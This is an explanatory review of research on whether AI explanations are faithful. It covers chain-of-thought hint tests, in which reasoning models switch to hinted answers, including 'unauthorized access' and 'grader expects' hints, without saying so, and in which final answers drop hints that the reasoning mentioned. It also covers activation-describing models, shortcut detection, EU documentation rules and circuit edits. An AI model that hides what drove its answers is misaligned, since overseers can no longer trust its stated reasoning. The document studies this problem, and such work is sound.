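Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that this reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. They added biasing cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer. This systematically changed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention the cues.

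Researchers have since turned this into a standard test. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its explanation acknowledges the hint:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six types of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

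These figures depend heavily on the judge. Young also used a keyword search, followed by a panel of three language models for unclear cases:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
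| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint gets the highest rate from the keyword search and the second-lowest from Claude Sonnet 4. This may be partly because the keyword search counts any mention of a professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

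Comparisons between studies are equally uncertain. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The study may also underestimate how often models acknowledge hints that influence them. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so models may sometimes have switched to the hinted answer by chance, with no influence to acknowledge.

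A person who reads only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but some final answers may omit the hint because they are usually short.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) places the cue inside the model's reasoning. For example, an inserted thought tells the model to avoid mentioning Einstein and gives either a mild reason or an extreme one, such as a hatred of humans. The paper tests whether the model admits that this thought shaped its answer. As the title indicates, models tend not to admit this.

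All these tests need reasoning that a judge can follow, so they would become less useful if the newest models' reasoning is less legible, as reported.

### When a true reason is incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests fail to distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A few sentences can't list everything that influenced a large network, so an explanation may omit the hint and still describe part of the real reasoning.

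One study gave hints to three small Llama and Gemma models, and the hint test classified at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful in every setting. The study also tested the same explanations in other ways, including replacing the whole explanation with three dots. This changed the model's answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. A changed answer shows that the model used the explanation, but not that the explanation gave the right reason.

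Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. With n for the responses that switched to the hinted answer and c for those that also mentioned the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For a hint from a professor, the chance was close to 90% for the Gemma model when k was 16, but it stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra responses made little difference.

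Even a model that rarely mentions the hint could come close to the 90% figure. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 responses would mention it 89% of the time. The model can evidently report the hint, but someone who reads a single response will usually not see it mentioned.

Overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient for the same output, gives another way for a true reason to be incomplete. Suppose a language model refuses loans to applicants who have missed several payments, and also to applicants who ask for too much relative to their income. One applicant has both problems, and the model explains the refusal by the missed payments alone. Someone who believes this explanation would make the following predictions:

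| Change to the application | Prediction from the explanation | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller loan | Refuse | Refuse |
| No missed payments | Approve | Refuse |
| Both changes | Approve | Approve |

The stated reason is true because the missed payments were enough to refuse the loan. But an applicant who cleared old debts in response would still not get the loan. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that many plausible explanations can fit the same behaviour after the fact.

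A hint test can't detect this kind of omission because it includes only cases where the hint changes the answer. If the model would have given the hinted answer anyway, the test excludes the case, even if the hint alone would have been enough to produce that answer.

### Do self-explanations help people predict a model?

Changing the application and comparing the model's answer with a prediction tests counterfactual simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to altered questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

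They took descriptions of people from real datasets, such as patients who might have heart disease, and asked each model for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. They then chose a similar case from the same data, usually one that differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the original model's answer to the new case, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

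normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%.

Each of the 18 models' explanations helped on average, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. But the benefit varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models didn't always answer consistently. Knowing all of Qwen3-32B's most likely answers would have given a gain of 77.8%, while its explanations gave 35.6%.

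Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. However, other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the benefit seems to come from reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer.

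Some explanations were worse than no explanation. About 5% to 15%, depending on the model, were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the new case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve.

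*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both human users and language models as predictors. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

These findings are compatible with the hint tests, because an explanation can correctly describe how a model weighs age and chest pain but omit a professor's remark that changed one answer. Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests will become less informative as models stop following hints, while simulatability will remain informative. But they warn that their measure is an average, which may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case, and that the models they tested had no clear reason to mislead.

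Simulatability checks only outputs, so it is a form of fidelity in which the explanation is a paragraph of text instead of a decision tree. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to write explanations that predict the models' behaviour. This could make explanations more useful, but the training doesn't reward describing the internal steps correctly.

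### Models trained to describe activations

Some researchers give a language model another model's activations and train it to describe them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about activations, such as whether they contain a particular piece of information. They report that these models match or exceed earlier methods on model-auditing tests.

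An oracle's answer can be hard to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the answer is plain text with no sign of certainty, and that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so a concept may be present even if the oracle doesn't mention it.

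Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, come closer to testing whether explanations match a model's internal mechanism. They trained models to describe what their features encode, how their internal activations affect one another and which input tokens influence an output. A model generally learned to explain itself better than other models learned to explain it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage isn't evidence of introspection, because it follows from the model's architecture, which already works with the same kind of activations. Li and colleagues also treated the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers, so their models could learn those methods' mistakes.

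In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained pairs of language models. One turns a list of activations from the model being explained into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. The pairs reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE, which is R² applied to activations) of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. The texts still contained many false claims about what the model being explained had just read, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training.

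An independent experiment, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, shows how little reconstruction says about truth. Its authors trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. Before the main training, one learned from Claude's ordinary descriptions of texts and the other from deliberately false ones. They then used Claude to judge the claims each autoencoder made:

| Initial descriptions | FVE after training | Plausible claims after training |
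|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough to rebuild much of the activation. The experiment used a small model and limited data. For Anthropic's autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 24% of claims about details.

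Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions captured something that affects the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activations included this. They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activations changed the rhyme about half the time. But when they replaced the model's original activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the rhyme did not change.

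This experiment is stronger evidence than reconstruction because it shows that information in the description can influence the output. It doesn't show how the model chose its rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their method a black box and say it can't reveal the algorithms a model uses.

In one case, they combined the method with an attribution graph, which does test mechanism. Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that the answer to a sum was 491, then ignored a faulty tool that returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model was using its earlier answer, and the graph supported this.

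A description of activations at one point can easily miss hidden duplication. If two attention heads write "Mary" into the running sum, "the model is about to name Mary" may be a correct description of the later activations, but it would also be correct if only one of the heads had written the name.

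## What does a reviewer miss when an explanation looks right?

A reviewer can find nothing wrong with an explanation and still approve a defective network. The explanation may omit a shortcut that nobody thought to look for, or a second copy of the logic that the reviewer wants to remove.

### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

Suppose an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. It relies on a tag that one hospital puts on its images, but the engineer doesn't know this. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether post-hoc explanations would reveal such a shortcut.

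They planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew what a correct explanation should show. For one network, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network used the tag, they took images that it had placed in other classes, added the tag and ran the network again:

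shortcut score = images that move to the tag's class / images tested

If 180 of 200 images move, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues required a network with a shortcut to score above 0.85 and a normal network to score below 0.10 on every shortcut.

They then compared saliency maps by visual similarity. Their rule of thumb treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for two methods on the hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method.

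| Maps compared | Plain gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on a tagged image, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network and normal network on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.75 |

A highlighted tag is weak evidence that a network uses the tag, because the maps highlighted it almost as much when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it. On a set of dog photographs, plain gradients even matched the ideal map better for the normal network (0.76) than for the network with the shortcut (0.71).

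The last row concerns a reviewer who has only untagged images. With guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps looked so similar that a reviewer would get little warning. The plain gradient maps differed more, so this part of the evidence against them is less decisive. But a reviewer usually has no normal version of the network for comparison, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag.

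TCAV, a concept test that measures how much a class depends on a concept the tester names, detected the tag and the stripes when the tester named them, but missed the blur even when it was named. When the tester named only medical concepts, the results for the two networks were too similar to tell apart. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps.

### What 200 reviewers decided

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. People were randomly split into two groups, and only one learned about possible shortcuts in advance. The table gives the median ratings. The influence method shows the training images that most affected a prediction.

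| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Shortcut model, not warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rated the shortcut model below the midpoint. Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject it conclusively.

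The explanations still had some effect. People who had no warning rated the shortcut model 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three explanations, and Adebayo and colleagues mark all three differences as statistically significant. But with the influence method, people also rated the normal model 3, so they had become more cautious without learning which model was defective.

The study covered image networks and three families of explanation. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a follow-up from the same year (2022), proposed a way to compare any kind of explanation method on shortcuts that the user doesn't know about. According to its full title, some explanations may be effective at detecting them. The first study's results are therefore a reason for caution about the methods it tested, but they don't prove that no explanation can expose an unknown shortcut.

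A hidden duplicate presents a similar difficulty. An analyst has to name the main components to search for their backups, just as a tester has to name a concept to use TCAV.

### When two methods disagree

Reviewers often try to guard against a misleading explanation by using several methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

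The data scientists didn't expect the scores themselves to match, because methods such as LIME and SHAP measure different things. They cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision:

| Rank | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments (lowers the chance) | Missed payments (lowers the chance) |
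| 2 | Income (raises it) | Loan size (raises it) |
| 3 | Loan size (lowers it) | Age (lowers it) |

Two of the three top features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only one feature, missed payments, has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Sign agreement is also 1/3, because the methods give opposite directions for loan size.

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models for tables, text and images. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on both the rank and the direction of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, agreement depended on how the methods divided the picture. LIME and a version of SHAP, which scored large regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001.

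In a second study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for a network that predicted whether a defendant was at high risk of reoffending. When the explanations disagreed, people chose the one from SHAP 66.7% of the time it appeared, and the one from a method that multiplies each gradient by the input value only 7.0% of the time. They often preferred a method because of its theory or recent publication (33%), or because its explanation fitted their intuition better (32%).

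Reviewers who choose between explanations by intuition favour plausibility over faithfulness. If a model relies on race, the explanation that reveals this may look less sensible than one that attributes the prediction to the number of earlier offences. A reviewer who trusts the more sensible-looking explanation would then discard the correct one.

Fourteen participants said they encountered disagreements between explanation methods in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five described no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed using a measure such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% either relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, but that is only 12 people.

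Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct if they measure different things, as they did for the word "excellent" in the film review. The reviewer has to work out which measurement matters for the decision.

All six methods in the study depend only on how the output responds to the input, so even perfect agreement among them can't rule out duplicated units that leave every output unchanged.

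*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This may help people who need consistent explanations, but agreement is weaker evidence of faithfulness if training rewarded it. Krishna and colleagues point to earlier research showing that people can make a model's explanations look acceptable without changing the model's decisions.

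### What EU law asks a provider to explain

Explanations also become part of official records. Under the EU AI Act, an organization that develops a high-risk AI system must write technical documentation before selling it or putting it into service. This documentation is meant to give authorities the information they need to assess compliance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 11 Technical Documentation*). A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

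The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents. Point 2(b) includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" in the design specifications, alongside the main design choices and what the system is designed to optimize. Point 2(e) covers human oversight, including technical measures that help deployers (the organizations using the system) interpret its outputs.

Neither point explicitly requires a circuit or any other account of a trained network's internal steps. A provider could describe the type of network, its inputs and its training objective without knowing which components produce a particular answer. Authorities may come to expect more, but how much more is unclear from the wording alone.

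According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people affected by a decision have a separate right to ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers most Annex III systems and applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can create exceptions. A refused loan applicant would probably learn more from the main reasons for the refusal than from a list of attention heads.

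### Would two analysts file the same circuit?

A provider could still submit a circuit as supporting evidence. Mahale's August 2026 preprint, *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether analysts who made different but defensible choices would file the same statement. It used GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between two names, for which Wang and colleagues had described a circuit in 2022.

Mahale took every option from a published implementation and registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment:

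| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How to score each connection | 7 |
| How to replace removed values | 7 |
| Which altered prompts to use, where needed | 4 |
| How to measure the circuit's performance | 4 |
| How strict a threshold to set | 3 |
| How to word the prompts | 2 |
| Which random sample of prompts to use | 5 |

One scoring option crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold and 7,561 produced a claim. A fixed program wrote each claim from the circuit. The main version classified the behaviour as mostly in early, middle or late layers, and the circuit as small, moderate or spread over many components.

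The flip rate is the chance that two randomly chosen combinations give different claims. With n for the number of combinations that give a particular claim and N for the total:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)), summed over all claims

If four of ten analysts make one claim, three make a second and three make a third, the share of pairs who make different claims is 1 − (12 + 6 + 6) / 90 ≈ 73%. The rate in the study was almost the same, at 73.2%. The most common claim, a widely spread circuit in early layers, accounted for 41.1% of the total, and the second most common, a small circuit in late layers, for 28.5%.

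These two claims contradict each other about where the behaviour takes place. But the circuits also differ greatly in size, and that explains much of the disagreement:

| Comparison | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| All claims | 73.2% |
| Same measure of performance | 59.4% |
| Claims about layers only | 57.3% |
| Claims about layers only, circuits of the same size | 27.1% |
| The same comparison for random circuits | 38.2% |

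The circuits the methods found were more consistent than random circuits of the same size, so they contained some information. The remaining 27.1% was still above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance. Standardizing the performance measure helped much more than standardizing any other single choice, and using the same random sample made almost no difference.

The 2,067 largest circuits each had 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and all of them led to the same claim, "early layers, widely spread". The published counts imply that they supplied about two-thirds of those claims. Random circuits of this size also led to a single claim, because they touched every component. For very large circuits, the claim may therefore depend more on the labelling program than on how the model chooses a name.

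### Do different filings describe different mechanisms?

Makou and colleagues had found that circuits with different connections can do the same work. If that were true here, analysts might be describing the same mechanism in different words. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits answered the same prompts correctly.

The circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, about what we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits were not interchangeable.

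Suppose two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and make unrelated mistakes. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of prompts but have a kappa of zero. That kappa is evidence against treating them as copies, but it can't show that their mechanisms differ, because they could share most of a mechanism and fail for different minor reasons.

The performance threshold also affects the result. Nearly all combinations (3,947 of 3,960) passed on comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of removing the circuit, but only 877 passed on sufficiency, which tests the circuit alone. More than half of the final claims therefore came from comprehensiveness. The circuits' accuracy ranged from about 51% to 95%, depending on their size, so a reviewer who also required high accuracy would reject many of them, and the rest might agree more often.

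The study has one author and covers one small model on one task. GPT-2's choice of a name is not a high-risk decision, and Mahale, rather than a regulator, wrote the rule that turns circuits into statements. The flip rate stayed between 70% and 77% when Mahale changed the boundaries between small, moderate and widely spread circuits. Mahale planned to repeat the study on Pythia-160M but had not done so when the preprint appeared.

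Mahale proposes that anyone filing a circuit should list the defensible settings, publish the program that turns circuits into claims, and report how often the most common claim occurs. An assessor could set the minimum at 80%, 90% or 95%. The most common claim in this study occurred 41.1% of the time, so it would fall below all three thresholds.

This would make disagreement visible without requiring a regulator to choose the correct method. The result would still depend on who lists the settings, since a provider could improve it by leaving out unfavorable ones. Even complete agreement would not prove that a circuit is complete, because every analyst's search could discard the same one of two equivalent paths.

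### An approved edit that leaves the behaviour in place

A missed duplicate may do little harm if people use the explanation only to predict how the unedited network behaves, but it can do harm when someone relies on the explanation to change the network.

Suppose a bank discovers that its loan network penalizes applicants from one district. The network refuses a loan when its refusal score is above 3. It has two detectors, A and B. In the formulas, "district" is 1 for applicants from the district and "joint" is 1 for couples who apply together. Each is 0 otherwise.

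- A = district
- B = ReLU(district + joint − 1 − A)
- refusal score = other factors + 2 × (A + B)

B is zero for every applicant as long as A works. An analyst reports that A adds 2 points for applicants from the district. This explanation predicts every decision correctly, and deleting B makes no difference. The bank proposes setting A to zero, and the reviewer approves.

Take two applications from the district, each with 1.5 points from other factors:

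| Application | Original network | A set to zero | A and B set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 3.5, refused | 1.5, approved | 1.5, approved |
| Joint | 3.5, refused | 3.5, refused | 1.5, approved |

The edit removes the penalty for single applicants, but B produces it instead for joint applicants. If 5% of applications from the district are joint, the average penalty falls from 2 points to 0.1, so the edit seems to have removed 95% of the problem. A reviewer who tests 20 random applications from the district has about a 36% chance of seeing no joint applications.

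The official record could look equally reassuring. Annex IV requires descriptions of relevant changes to a system, along with test logs and signed test reports. The bank could truthfully record that it found a detector, disabled it and saw the refusals stop in its tests. A couple who complained later might hear that their district no longer counts against them.

Removing A and then testing the other components would reveal B, but only if the test includes joint applications. The bank should also test the edited network separately on each kind of application, because the overall average hides the results for couples. If B had worked for single applicants too, rerunning the refused cases would have revealed it.

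Language models show partial versions of this problem. If we deleted only GPT-2 small's three name movers, or only the two neurons that are enough for Llama-3.1-8B's choice of word after "an", much of the behaviour would remain.

### Finding a fact is different from knowing where to edit it

People edit language models to correct outdated facts and try to make them "unlearn" information they shouldn't reveal. Both tasks may start by locating components that help produce the old answer, but the best place to change an answer may not be where the network stores the fact.

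Suppose a model names a company's former director, Smith, instead of the new one, Jones. Two components each add 2 points to "Smith". A third component has no role in recalling the director but can influence the final scores:

| Edit | "Smith" | "Jones" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | Smith |
| Remove one Smith component | 2 | 0 | Smith |
| Remove both Smith components | 0 | 0 | Neither is ahead |
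| Make the third component add 5 to "Jones" | 4 | 5 | Jones |

Whether an edit works can't by itself confirm where the network stored the fact. Removing only one of the two components that hold it fails, even though the analyst correctly located part of the fact, and an edit to the third component, which never held the fact, succeeds.

The successful edit may be good enough for someone who only wants the right name, but it isn't enough for unlearning, because both Smith components still work. If a reworded question makes the third component add only 3 points to "Jones", the model will answer "Smith" again, by 4 points to 3. A reviewer who tests only the original question won't see this.

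In experiments on two-step questions, Yavuz often found two separate sets of neurons that could each change an answer. Changing an answer by editing one set is therefore weak evidence that only that set can change it.

A reviewer also needs a new explanation after the network is edited. *Circuit-Diff* showed that a transcoder trained before the edit can still get almost the same completeness score afterwards. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date, and for an edited network that should mean repeating the tests as well as revising the description.
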